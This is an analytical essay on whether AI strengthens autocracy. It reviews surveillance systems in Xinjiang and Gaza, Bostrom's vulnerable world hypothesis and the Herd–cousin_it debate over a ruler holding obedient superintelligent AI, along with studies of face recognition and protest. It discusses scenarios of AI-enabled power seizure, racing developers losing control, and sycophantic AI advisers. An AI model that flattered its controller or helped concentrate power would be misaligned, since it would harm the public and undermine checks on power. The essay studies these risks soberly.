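
Scholars of digital authoritarianism often object to calling AI-enabled autocracy a future risk. According to the investigations that Sania and colleagues collected, the signs of criminality on the Xinjiang police platform include a person's emotions and changes in their facial expression or skin pores. Some cameras there run software that tries to pick out Uyghurs by their appearance. In Gaza, Lavender was more likely to mark people as militants if they changed phones or addresses every few months, as many people do in a war.

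None of this required a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Sania and colleagues conclude that AI-enabled authoritarianism is a current risk that doesn't depend on highly capable models. They contrast this with treating it as an emerging risk that depends on progress in the most advanced AI, citing Bengio's 2023 essay and Forethought's report on coups. Of the six systems, only SlimmeCheck has definitely closed. Lavender is reportedly out of use, and the other four are still gaining users or territory.

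The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, sees the present danger in the power of large technology companies. It argues in *Artificial Power* that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of that power, and it wants the public to confront it now. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* is scathing about some other fears. It lists the fear that AI will "supercharge authoritarian mind-control" among the speculations that have spread from talk of the Singularity, a supposed moment when machine intelligence races beyond human understanding. It suggests that novelists usually handle such ideas more carefully than non-fiction writers do.

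People who worry about a future catastrophe can accept nearly all of the evidence about present harm. They reply that existing abuses show what governments would do with better tools, and that the possible scale of future abuse still matters. Detaining people on absurd grounds is terrible, but the victims may still have relatives abroad, journalists may investigate, and the government might one day change course. People who study coups ask what would happen if those possibilities disappeared.

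The two sides differ mostly in emphasis. Sania and colleagues recommend strict limits on data-sharing between agencies, deadlines for deleting data, and performance tests that systems must pass before any pilot. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship could support all of these. The two groups also overlap. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative funded the institute behind the Sania study, and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, commented on a draft.

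The claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present victims can be tested, but Sania and colleagues don't test it. It is most plausible where remedies for present and catastrophic harms compete for money or political effort. Rules about number-plate cameras, for example, would do little to stop officers from using an AI-controlled army in a coup, and an Amsterdam welfare applicant would gain little from checks on military AI.

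The study covers only six systems, which can't represent every use of AI by governments, and it relies on public sources in English about systems that armies and companies often keep secret. It also treats a welfare program and a military targeting system as comparable cases. The study is good evidence that serious abuse doesn't need advanced AI, but it doesn't show how much worse advanced AI would make that abuse.

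### Why correction would have to fail

In their October 2026 analysis of how AI could destroy humanity's future, Sienicki and Sienicki accept that surveillance, prediction and persuasion could strengthen whoever controls them, but deny that this is enough to establish a catastrophe. They say a full argument must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Each step needs its own evidence. Showing that AI has taken over important decisions, for example, doesn't show that people could never take them back, and even a long failure to recover doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

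Their treatment of probability shows where a bloodless autocracy would fit. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part, and let E be a permanent loss, whether by extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. Q is the probability of avoiding every such loss if C happens. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose, for illustration, that C has a 10 per cent chance of happening and that Q is 95 per cent. The first term is then half a per cent. A regime that took control quietly and killed few people would add nothing to that term, because no catastrophe of type C would have occurred. It would fall under the second term, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that leaving that term out means assuming it is zero. Their demand for a causal story therefore leaves room for a risk from autocracy, but people who fear that risk would have to explain how every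 way back would be lost.

They also consider the hope that institutions will adapt, as they did to the dangers of aviation and nuclear energy. They write that past success shows improvement is possible, but can't show that safeguards will be adequate in a particular case. Optimists therefore also have to explain what would cause institutions to adapt.

Autocracy also differs from most technological dangers because the ruler attacks the institutions that could correct the problem. An airline can't normally dismiss the people who investigate its crashes, but an autocrat can dismiss judges, close newspapers and postpone elections. This could prevent correction, but not necessarily forever, since past autocrats did all these things and most of their regimes still ended.

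The proof needed depends on the claim. Anyone who calls AI-enabled autocracy an existential catastrophe can fairly be asked to explain why it would be permanent. To be catastrophic, it only has to go uncorrected for long enough to cause enormous harm, as several autocracies did in the twentieth century without AI. Whether AI would make such failures of correction more frequent or longer is an empirical question, but people who agree on the evidence may still disagree about how much precaution to take before it is answered.

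## The case that concentrated control may be the lesser danger

Some people accept that it would be dangerous for a few rulers to control powerful AI, but think the likely alternatives are worse, for three separate reasons. If millions of people have AI that can design weapons, one of them may use it to kill an enormous number of people. Many developers racing each other may cut corners on safety. And a ruler with nothing left to fear might treat people much better than past dictators did. A related foreign policy argument is that democracies should take a decisive lead in AI before an autocracy does.

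### Weapons that anyone could make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students would guess why and foreign scientists would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would soon be destroying cities. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very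 hard to produce.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
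2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motivations. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well short of extinction.

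The danger grows quickly with the number of people who hold the weapon. If each of N people independently has a probability p of using it, the probability that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the chance that any one holder uses the technology destructively is one in a million. The chance that at least one does is 0.01 per cent with a hundred holders, 63 per cent with a million, and over 99 per cent with five million. How much this matters depends on how much harm one use can cause. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but if they could make a germ that kills billions with the same effort, a single success would be enough for a global catastrophe.

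Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds that none works in general. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. Persuasion would have to reach almost everyone, and he guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones helps when researchers can foresee the danger, but some discoveries will surprise them. The remaining options are much stronger policing and a global authority that can compel reluctant states to take part.

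Bostrom describes what the policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the person or dispatch a drone. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

He doesn't recommend building such a system, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He calls the system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. But it would take years to build, and the warning before a disaster might be only days, so governments may have to decide whether to build it before they know whether they need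 it.

This argument supports only the power to stop a few acts that almost everyone opposes. It doesn't require a ruler who also decides what people may read or who may stand for office. But a camera that can find a bomb-maker can also find a dissident. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that operates only when several independent parties consent, with each seeing only the information it needs. He also notes that, for his hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would be enough. The argument can therefore support either a system with divided control or a world hegemon, and the hegemon may be easier to establish.

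In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that we are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if we stay in the default condition. Nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern technologies that don't exist yet. Nielsen held the friendly view for most of his life and now has doubts. But the freedom tags repel him, and he asks whether someone could design surveillance that catches the worst threats while protecting liberty at least as well as we do today.

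He finds some hope in the fact that governments have barely tried safeguards. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, no competition, and no division of work among people with different motives. He also points out that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done people relatively little harm. This second point is weaker because an AI-enabled autocracy, unlike Apple, would have prisons and write the laws it operates under.

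### Whether defences would keep up

In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, applied the proliferation argument to AI itself in a debate with a writer who uses the name cousin_it. Herd argues that the analogy with private gun ownership fails because a gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, while an AI that can design better AI and new weapons is more like a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb.

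He thinks a world full of such systems would be safe only if defence beat attack in every field, since one exception could be fatal. The alternatives are to watch everyone closely or to let a stronger AI police the weaker ones. Either way, whoever ran the policing could overpower everyone else, so distributing the weaker systems widely would have achieved little.

Cousin_it replies that the power needed to threaten the world keeps rising, because everyone else's technology improves too. If someone makes a virus in a basement, another person's AI can find a cure. Police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and the largest weapons are the easiest for a big state to detect. He also denies that weapons of mass destruction have been getting easier to build. He argues that only powerful countries can make nuclear weapons, and that such countries could always kill on a huge scale, as the Mongols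 did.

The virus is cousin_it's weakest example. A virus spreads by itself, but a cure has to reach huge numbers of people after someone has noticed the outbreak. Amodei expects attackers to keep the advantage in biology for this reason, though he is more hopeful about defence against cyberattacks. Cousin_it accepts that his argument doesn't cover every possible weapon, but he would still take that chance because he thinks the harm from overlords is much more certain.

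He also points out that famines killed many millions of people in India under British rule but stopped with independence. That is a good reason to think rulers who answer to the people will try harder to feed them. But it is little help in thinking about weapons, because Indian independence did not give each citizen the means to destroy a city.

Both men write mostly as if either a few people or nearly everybody must control the AI. A reader of the debate pointed out that AI companies already do something in between by selling access to their best models to almost anyone who can pay, but refusing certain requests. Millions of people can use a powerful system without being able to remove its limits. The reader thought that for this to work with much stronger AI, the system would have to be far harder for a company, hackers or a head of state to seize, and the public should have more say over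 the limits.

This is a serious alternative to autocracy, but it falls short of wide distribution because somebody still controls the computers. Herd would keep models open for now, since he thinks open-weight models, including the next generation, probably make the world safer. His argument applies only to systems that could threaten humanity's existence.

### Racing and safety

Suppose an AI company needs six months to test a new system properly and its nearest competitor is three months behind. If it finishes the tests, it loses the lead. A company with no competitors could take the full six months or longer. 80,000 Hours accepts this as a real advantage of concentrated power, and adds that a world with only one great power would have no great-power wars.

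Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations showed that it wouldn't. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't. Bostrom thinks the leading developer in a race to superintelligence could likewise have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing to someone more reckless.

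A monopoly would remove that pressure, but people can make terrible mistakes without it. Before an American bomb test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of six megatons and got fifteen, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. A sole AI developer could make a similar error, and no outsider would have a comparable system to check its work against. The developer might also be unwilling to hear about the error, if Bengio is right that autocrats take more risks with AI.

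80,000 Hours also argues that the struggle to become the sole developer could be more dangerous than ordinary competition. If the winner gets everything, each competitor has more reason to take risks and to sabotage the others. The safety benefits of having a single developer come only after somebody has won.

Requiring every company to pass the same tests before releasing a model would also give developers time, because it would remove much of the advantage of skipping tests. Amodei proposes mandatory testing by independent experts, with government power to block dangerous models. A national rule can't bind foreign competitors, so the case for a monopoly is strongest where countries can't agree on common rules or check that others are complying.

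Racing matters a great deal to Herd's position. He says he would be undecided between concentrating AI and spreading it if developers were in no danger of losing control of it. Someone who thinks that danger is small, or that regulation could handle it, therefore has much less reason to accept his preference for concentration.

### Whether a secure ruler would improve

Herd's most original claim is that completely secure power would make most people better. He argues that past rulers were cruel largely because they were threatened, misinformed and short of resources. Many kings knew that their enemies might torture them and kill their families if they lost the throne, and even the strongest ruler could not prevent his own death.

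Herd's example for misinformation is the "Ryazan miracle" in the Soviet Union. A regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. He later killed himself in disgrace. Herd thinks that failures of this kind, especially famines, killed far more people under dictators than malice did. For resources, he points to Leopold II of Belgium, who brutalised the people of the Congo to get rubber, and to Russian nobles, who exploited their serfs most harshly when they faced ruin themselves.

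A ruler with an obedient superintelligent AI would have none of these problems. Nobody could overthrow him, the AI would tell him the truth, and he could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than ill, so generosity this cheap would be enough to produce a decent world. Over decades or centuries, the ruler would hear criticism, ask his AI whether the critics were right, and slowly correct his views. He could tell the AI to flatter him, but Herd thinks he would remember giving the order, which would make deceiving himself harder than it ordinarily is.

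Herd puts the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90 to 99 per cent if one person gains control of such an AI and keeps it for as long as they want. He puts the chance of very bad outcomes at 1 to 10 per cent, mainly because the ruler might be a sadist or feel no empathy. He assumes that someone has already taken control, so his figures aren't comparable with Caplan's estimate of how likely a totalitarian world government is to arise.

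Herd has many doubts about his own numbers. He has found almost no other close analysis of the question and has spent limited time on it himself. His knowledge of Russian serfdom comes entirely from asking AI models. He judges several dull futures unlikely because he can't imagine anyone choosing them forever, which he calls "an awfully weak means of reasoning". He would prefer a small, cooperative group to a single ruler, ideally under democratic direction, and he says the question is far too uncertain to bet the future on.

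Cousin_it draws the opposite lesson from Leopold, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. Since the ruler was the same, cousin_it thinks the difference in power explains the difference in treatment. But the Congo had both rubber and people who couldn't resist, so the case fits either explanation. Cousin_it's better example is the early United States, which had little need for Native Americans' labour. This did not protect them, because settlers wanted their land. Herd answers that a ruler with superintelligent AI would not need to take anyone's land either. Cousin_it doubts that such a ruler would care about existing people when he could create new ones he liked better.

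A generous ruler might also want to improve people according to his own ideology or religion. Cousin_it's examples are conversion therapy for gay people and the Soviet attempt to create a "New Soviet Man". Neither came mainly from greed or fear, and facts don't always change a believer's mind. Cousin_it also doesn't expect the honest adviser to last, because rulers have always wanted yes-men and will want the same from AI.

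The reader who described the companies' middle way also disputed the idea that comfort leads to moral growth. People often change their views because something has gone wrong in their lives, and a ruler with unlimited entertainment might never feel the need to. The reader argues that we would not expect a three-year-old to grow into a wise adult if he got everything he asked for and faced difficulties only when he requested them.

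Unlimited time doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that each day there is a small probability g that the ruler asks his AI for something that starts him on a path of moral improvement, and a small probability b that he asks for something that ends any chance of it, such as a change to his own mind. If he never makes both requests on the same day, the probability that the good one comes first is:

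g ÷ (g + b)

If b is three times g, that probability is 25 per cent, whether the ruler stays in power for a century or a million years. Herd's argument requires the good request to be much more likely than the bad one, and he has no evidence about how likely either is.

The AI would also influence which requests the ruler made. Herd expects that most people, after long reflection, would arrive at something like libertarian utilitarianism, which would let others live freely and try to make their lives go well. The reader suspects that this is just the view Herd finds convincing. An AI adviser could tell the ruler, perhaps truthfully, that he would be happier as a Confucian, a Christian or a Scientologist. If so, the people who trained the AI might shape the future more than the ruler's own character does.

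Herd replied that the ruler need not change his values. He would only have to care slightly more about people's happiness than about their suffering, and then tell the AI to make their lives better. This claim is more modest and easier to believe than the idea that power purifies. But it depends on the ruler's starting character, and Herd accepts that callous and sadistic people are more common among the powerful than in the general population. A ruler could also do harm if he sincerely believed that conversion therapy makes people's lives better.

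The case also depends on how long the ruler would have rivals. If several overlords compete, cousin_it expects those who spend least on ordinary people to win, however much wealth there is. Herd thinks the intense competition would be brief, and that even 1 per cent of a rapidly growing economy would make everyone richer than ever before. His hopes for the ruler's character apply only once the competition is over. He agrees that until then, the pressures that made past rulers cruel would still operate and might be worse.

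They disagree less than their essays suggest. Both would prefer that nobody build superintelligent AI under present conditions, or that developers make it act on good values instead of obeying particular people. After the debate, Herd wrote that he had mainly been arguing against giving everyone an AI capable of taking over the world, and cousin_it against giving one to the elite. He thought the two points were compatible and that we should do neither.

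### A decisive lead for democracies

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to lead in AI, and does not want any one ruler or country to control it. He thinks somebody will lead, and that an autocracy would be worse. He compares a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Coalition members would share chips and chip-making equipment, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Each would remain sovereign, and other countries could join once they met the standards, until ideally the whole world belonged.

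Unlike Herd's proposal, this doesn't depend on one person's character, and voters could still remove their leaders. But Amodei also wants the coalition to be strong enough to contain autocracies and limit how they use AI against their own people, which requires much more power than self-defence does. A coalition that could stop any government from abusing its citizens would be too strong for outside governments to restrain if it abused its position.

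The lead could also concentrate power within the leading country. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional case in which the American government, afraid that China will overtake it, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. One company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. The president later tries to block a merger that would leave one company with 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models predict that blocking it would bring economic collapse and a Chinese lead, so the plan is dropped. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to. The story isn't evidence, but it is a plausible account of how fear of a foreign autocracy could weaken the checks on power at home.

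Amodei compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. He argues that they should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. This rule is sensible, but governments would have to obey it when their AI tools were strongest and a foreign threat gave them their best excuse to break it.

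China's reaction is another problem. Measures that one country considers defensive often look like preparations for attack to its rival, which then arms itself, a pattern that international relations scholars call the security dilemma. A Chinese official who read that democracies should "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes, and use AI to weaken them from the inside, would have good reason to speed up China's programme. Seeking a lead would then produce the race that makes developers cut corners. Careful testing might be possible with a lead of several years, but probably not with one of a few months.

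Anthropic has a commercial stake in this policy, including a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to The Decoder, but that doesn't make the case for a democratic lead wrong. If powerful AI is coming soon and countries can't agree to slow down, somebody will lead, and most people would rather it were a government that voters can remove.

How much power that government gains depends partly on where the computers are. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that more countries control the means to run advanced AI. An American president who wanted to misuse the coalition's AI would then need other governments to cooperate, or have to manage without their computers. People outside the coalition would still have no vote in any of its governments.

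## Whether AI surveillance and classification strengthen autocracies

A government that watches its people more closely might face fewer protests, need fewer police or stay in power longer. Researchers have studied all three effects, and the evidence is much better on protest than on staying in power. Most of the evidence concerns databases, cameras, censorship and face recognition before 2021. Estimates of what language models would add still rest mostly on calculation.

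### The price of reading everything people say

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is the usual standard of comparison. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the German agency that kept its files. That was one employee or informer for every 57 residents in a country of about 16 million. The ministry also needed all its staff to be loyal. Gieseke explains in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit* that it held everyone, from the kitchen helpers to the minister, to special political standards.

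Few dictators could build anything similar. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright report in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* that North Korea has one security agent or informer for every 40 people. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had one for every 5,090, and Chad under Hissène Habré had one for every 10,000.

Now suppose that a language model reads a transcript of everything 16 million people say. Someone who speaks about 16,000 words a day produces about 21,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For the whole country, one day's speech comes to:

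16 million × 21,000 = 336 billion tokens

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the reading would cost $336,000 a day, or about $123 million a year. That is $7.67 a year per resident, or about $1,350 for each of the Stasi's full-time employees, which is far less than a salary. Prices vary widely between models. The reading would cost $12 million a year at a tenth of that price and $1.2 billion at ten times that price. If the model also wrote a 200-token note on every resident every day, at $5 per million tokens, that would add only $16,000 a day.

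People could never have read transcripts of everything a population says. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, which is what seven or eight people say in a day. East Germany would have needed more than two million full-time readers to cover everyone. The Stasi's entire full-time staff, doing nothing else, could have covered about 4 per cent of the population.

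The calculation leaves out collection and transcription, which would probably cost much more than the reading. The government would have to put a microphone near every person or hack every phone, then move and store the recordings. Bostrom estimates that his "freedom tags" would cost $140 per person per year, about eighteen times the cost of the reading alone. Starting with messages and posts would be easier because people have already typed them. The Stasi's people also broke into apartments and disrupted opposition groups from within, which a system that only reads transcripts cannot do.

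Cheap automated surveillance may matter most to governments that could never have afforded an agency like the Stasi. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues point out that a government can now buy surveillance technology abroad and train a small group of officials to use it. Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, has supplied it to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes. A government like Habré's would still need its people to own phones, and police to act on what the software found.

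### Eleven million suspects

Reading everyone's messages is useful only if the model can tell which people matter. Suppose a government wants to find the organisers of protests among a billion adults, and that 0.1 per cent of them, or one million people, are organisers. It has a test with 99 per cent sensitivity, which means that it flags 99 of every 100 organisers. The test also has 99 per cent specificity, which means that it clears 99 of every 100 other people. The results would be:

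Organisers flagged: 1 million × 0.99 = 990,000

Others flagged: 999 million × 0.01 = 9,990,000

The government gets a list of about 11 million names, and only 9 per cent of them are organisers. The test is very accurate, but so few people are organisers that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct identifications.

A second, equally accurate test would cut the list to about 1.1 million names, 91 per cent of them organisers, if its errors were independent of the first test's. But the errors would probably overlap, because any model that processes a man's jokes about the president will rate him as more suspicious. The police also have no reliable list of organisers against which to check the test, so even 99 per cent accuracy is a generous assumption.

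A ruler might not mind the errors. A list on which 9 per cent of people are organisers still contains about ninety times as many organisers as a random list of the same length. The police could apply simple measures to all 11 million, such as phoning them before a national holiday or refusing to sell them train tickets to the capital. Most of the harm would fall on innocent people, and their neighbours might become more careful. A ruler who fears one missed organiser more than a thousand wrongful arrests may even want a test that flags more people.

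Errors do harm the ruler when the punishment is severe. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2020) cites research which found that large-scale, indiscriminate repression lowers economic productivity, provokes protest and can split the ruling elite. People also have less reason to obey if the police arrest them anyway. A government can therefore tolerate many more mistakes when it phones people than when it imprisons them.

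A much smaller share of the people flagged would be false positives if a ruler tested only his senior officials. Suppose that ten of his 200 officials are the secret sceptics whom Caplan considered the main threat to such regimes. The same test would flag about ten sceptics and two loyalists, so more than 80 per cent of the people on the list would be real sceptics. The ruler could then have investigators check everyone on it. Senior officials have had years of practice in hiding their opinions, though, so the test would probably be less accurate on them than on the public.

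### The Xinjiang platform

The authorities in Xinjiang act as though errors matter very little. The region's Public Security Bureau developed its police platform, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. According to the investigations that Sania and colleagues collected, the platform's sources include data on utility use and second-hand car databases. Officials add reports on residents' religious lives, including whether someone has donated to a mosque or preached without permission.

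Kendall-Taylor and colleagues report that more than a million Uyghurs are in detention. They describe whole neighbourhoods behind gates where face-recognition software determines who may pass and whom the police will detain on the spot.

The platform is powerful largely because it joins records. The police can do little with a record of a donation to a mosque until they can connect it to a name, an address and a phone. Once they can, even a simple hand-written rule can produce a list of people to detain.

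Outsiders know about the platform from leaked screenshots, procurement notices and the testimony of people it affected. The government has not published results from any trial, so outsiders cannot say how many of the people the platform flagged had planned violence. They also do not know what the authorities would count as a mistake. Detaining a harmless farmer was an error if the aim was to find a few terrorists, but not if it was to subdue an ethnic group. Xinjiang is therefore strong evidence that classification can do enormous harm, but it reveals little about whether the software can identify the government's real opponents.

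### Face recognition and protest in China

Xinjiang's regional government signs almost 40 per cent of the region's police contracts for AI, but in much of the rest of China local governments buy it. Researchers can therefore compare places that bought a lot of AI with places that bought little. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) did this for face recognition, matching 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and AI companies with records of local unrest since the early 2010s. Each observation covers one prefecture (an administrative area smaller than a province) in one quarter of a year.

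The study first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after a police department bought AI, it was hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks.

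It is harder to find out whether the AI works. A simple comparison would make it look useless or harmful, because the places with the most unrest buy the most AI. Beraja and colleagues solved this problem with the weather. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people in a particular prefecture also take to the streets. The researchers asked whether weather that usually goes with unrest had a smaller effect where the police already owned more AI. Their main estimate was:

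Effect of such weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × AI

Here AI stands for the prefecture's stock of police AI, in standard deviations above the average. The effect is 0.92 in an average prefecture and 0.69, a quarter smaller, in one with a stock one standard deviation larger. Where the police had large stocks of both AI and cameras, the reduction was half or more. Cameras alone made no clear difference, which suggests that the software accounted for much of the reduction. AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought made no difference either. If prefectures that adopt new technology were simply better governed, that AI should also have been associated with less unrest.

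The size of the effect is uncertain. For AI without cameras, the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Prefectures that bought police AI may also have taken other steps that the researchers could not observe, such as recruiting informers. People who protest only in good weather are probably the easiest to deter, so face recognition may be much less effective against people desperate enough to march in a storm.

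The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a typical company had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Police spending driven by fear of protest therefore helped pay for an industry that sells abroad. Beraja and colleagues use the term "AI-tocracy" for a regime that gains from AI in this way and supports AI innovation in return. They add that AI is not the main source of China's political stability, at least not yet.

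### More prisoners and less welfare

Fewer protests could mean that people are happier or that they are more afraid. In Xu's theory, a protest needs a few radicals to start it and many moderates to join in. The ruler would like to arrest the radicals but can't identify them, because everyone hides their opinions. He therefore spends money on things that benefit everyone, such as clinics and farm support, to keep the moderates at home. Once surveillance reveals the radicals, it is cheaper to arrest them, and he has less reason to spend money on these benefits.

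Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that China began to build around 2000. Its first phase created population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance. About 40 prefectures had completed it by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Public security spending rose 11.6 per cent more in the early group than in the late group. A method that accounts for each county's earlier spending gives 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits.

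The second phase brought street cameras to 660 pilot counties in three waves, which finished in 2008, 2010 and 2012. The average county had 0.13 recorded political prisoners a year, and the cameras added about 0.1, nearly doubling the number. The recorded total for the whole country was fewer than 400 prisoners a year, and the true total is almost certainly higher. The increase remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

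Welfare changed in the direction Xu predicted. In counties that completed the first phase early, annual security spending rose by about 29 million yuan more than elsewhere, while welfare spending rose by about 31 million yuan less. Agricultural spending also grew more slowly, but education spending barely differed. Areas with camera pilots ended up with 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had. Welfare did not fall in absolute terms, but surveillance seems to have harmed even people the police never suspected of anything.

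Herd hopes that secure rulers become generous, but Chinese officials became more secure and gave people less. This may not apply to the ruler Herd imagines, who would not have the tight budgets that county governments have.

The gap in prisoner numbers between pilot counties and others had closed by 2017. Local police may have already arrested nearly all the dissidents they wanted to, which would make surveillance a lasting success. Or people may have learned to avoid the cameras and censors, which would mean surveillance had begun to fail. Xu's data don't show which explanation is right.

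Later research gives some support to each. Xu, in work summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), found that digital surveillance and human informers both discourage political activity, but that people mind digital surveillance less, so a government can expand it quickly without much resistance. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, found that surveillance in China also makes people more obedient in everyday matters, but that the effect fades as they get used to the cameras and learn how much they can get away with.

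*Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at Glance, 2022) points out that governments tend to use extreme violence after activists have already mobilised, whereas digital tools help them act earlier. A country with very effective surveillance might therefore look peaceful to anyone who counts only massacres and torture.

### Whether such regimes last longer

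Fewer protests should help a dictator survive, because protests have become a greater danger to dictators. Between 1946 and 2000, protests ended 16 per cent of the dictatorships that fell, and coups ended about a third. Between 2001 and 2017, protests ended 23 per cent and coups only 9 per cent.

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, examined whether digital repression helps dictatorships around the world survive. They built an index from expert ratings of six practices, including internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring. When a regime's score rose by one point, slightly more than one standard deviation, the chance of any protest the following year fell by four to six percentage points. This is a modest reduction, since the usual chance was 58 per cent.

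Governments that increased digital repression also increased torture and political killings. Some people had expected digital control to replace violence, since a ruler who can prevent a protest doesn't need to shoot protesters. Frantz and colleagues think better information makes violence more useful, because the police know whom to attack. Egypt, for example, put spyware on dissidents' phones, which helped it arrest at least 33 opposition figures.

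The results on survival are much weaker. About 3.7 per cent of dictatorships collapsed in any given year. Those that scored one point higher on the index had a risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, a reduction of roughly a third. But this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two other standard methods. When a regime increased its own digital repression, the effect on its risk of collapse was close to zero.

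Comparing one regime with another can easily mislead, because strength can help a state both censor the internet and resist a coup. North Korea has the highest score on the index, but its government has been in power since 1948 and would probably have survived without digital tools. Following each regime over time avoids this problem, but there were only 41 collapses in the period, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from these tools.

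The same three researchers were much more confident when they wrote for a general audience. In *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, they state that digital autocracies have "grown far more durable" than earlier dictatorships and than less digital ones. They note that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years before 2000 and nearly 25 years afterwards. But many other things changed around the end of the Cold War, and their own statistical tests don't show that technology caused the increase.

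Most of the practices in the index also need little or no AI. For example, any government that controls the telephone companies can shut down the internet. The study is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a dictator could have every message read and understood. For now, there is fairly good evidence that digital surveillance reduces protest, but no good evidence that it keeps regimes in power longer.

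### What the Stasi did to East Germans

The Stasi grew nearly every year, but the East German regime it protected still fell. Citizens began occupying its offices in December 1989 and stormed its Berlin headquarters the following month. This shows that a government can know a great deal about its people and still lose control of them. One case can't prove that surveillance fails, however, especially since the regime also depended on Soviet support.

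The effects of Stasi surveillance outlasted East Germany. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighbouring East German counties on either side of a district border. The government in Berlin made nearly all political decisions for the whole country, but each Stasi district office ran its own network, and some recruited many more informers than others. People a few kilometres apart therefore had similar lives in most respects but different chances of having an informer among their friends.

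After reunification, people from the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers less and were more willing to take revenge on someone who had wronged them. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to be self-employed. Where the density of informers had been one standard deviation higher, trust was 0.1 standard deviations lower, monthly income was 84 euros lower, and people had spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed.

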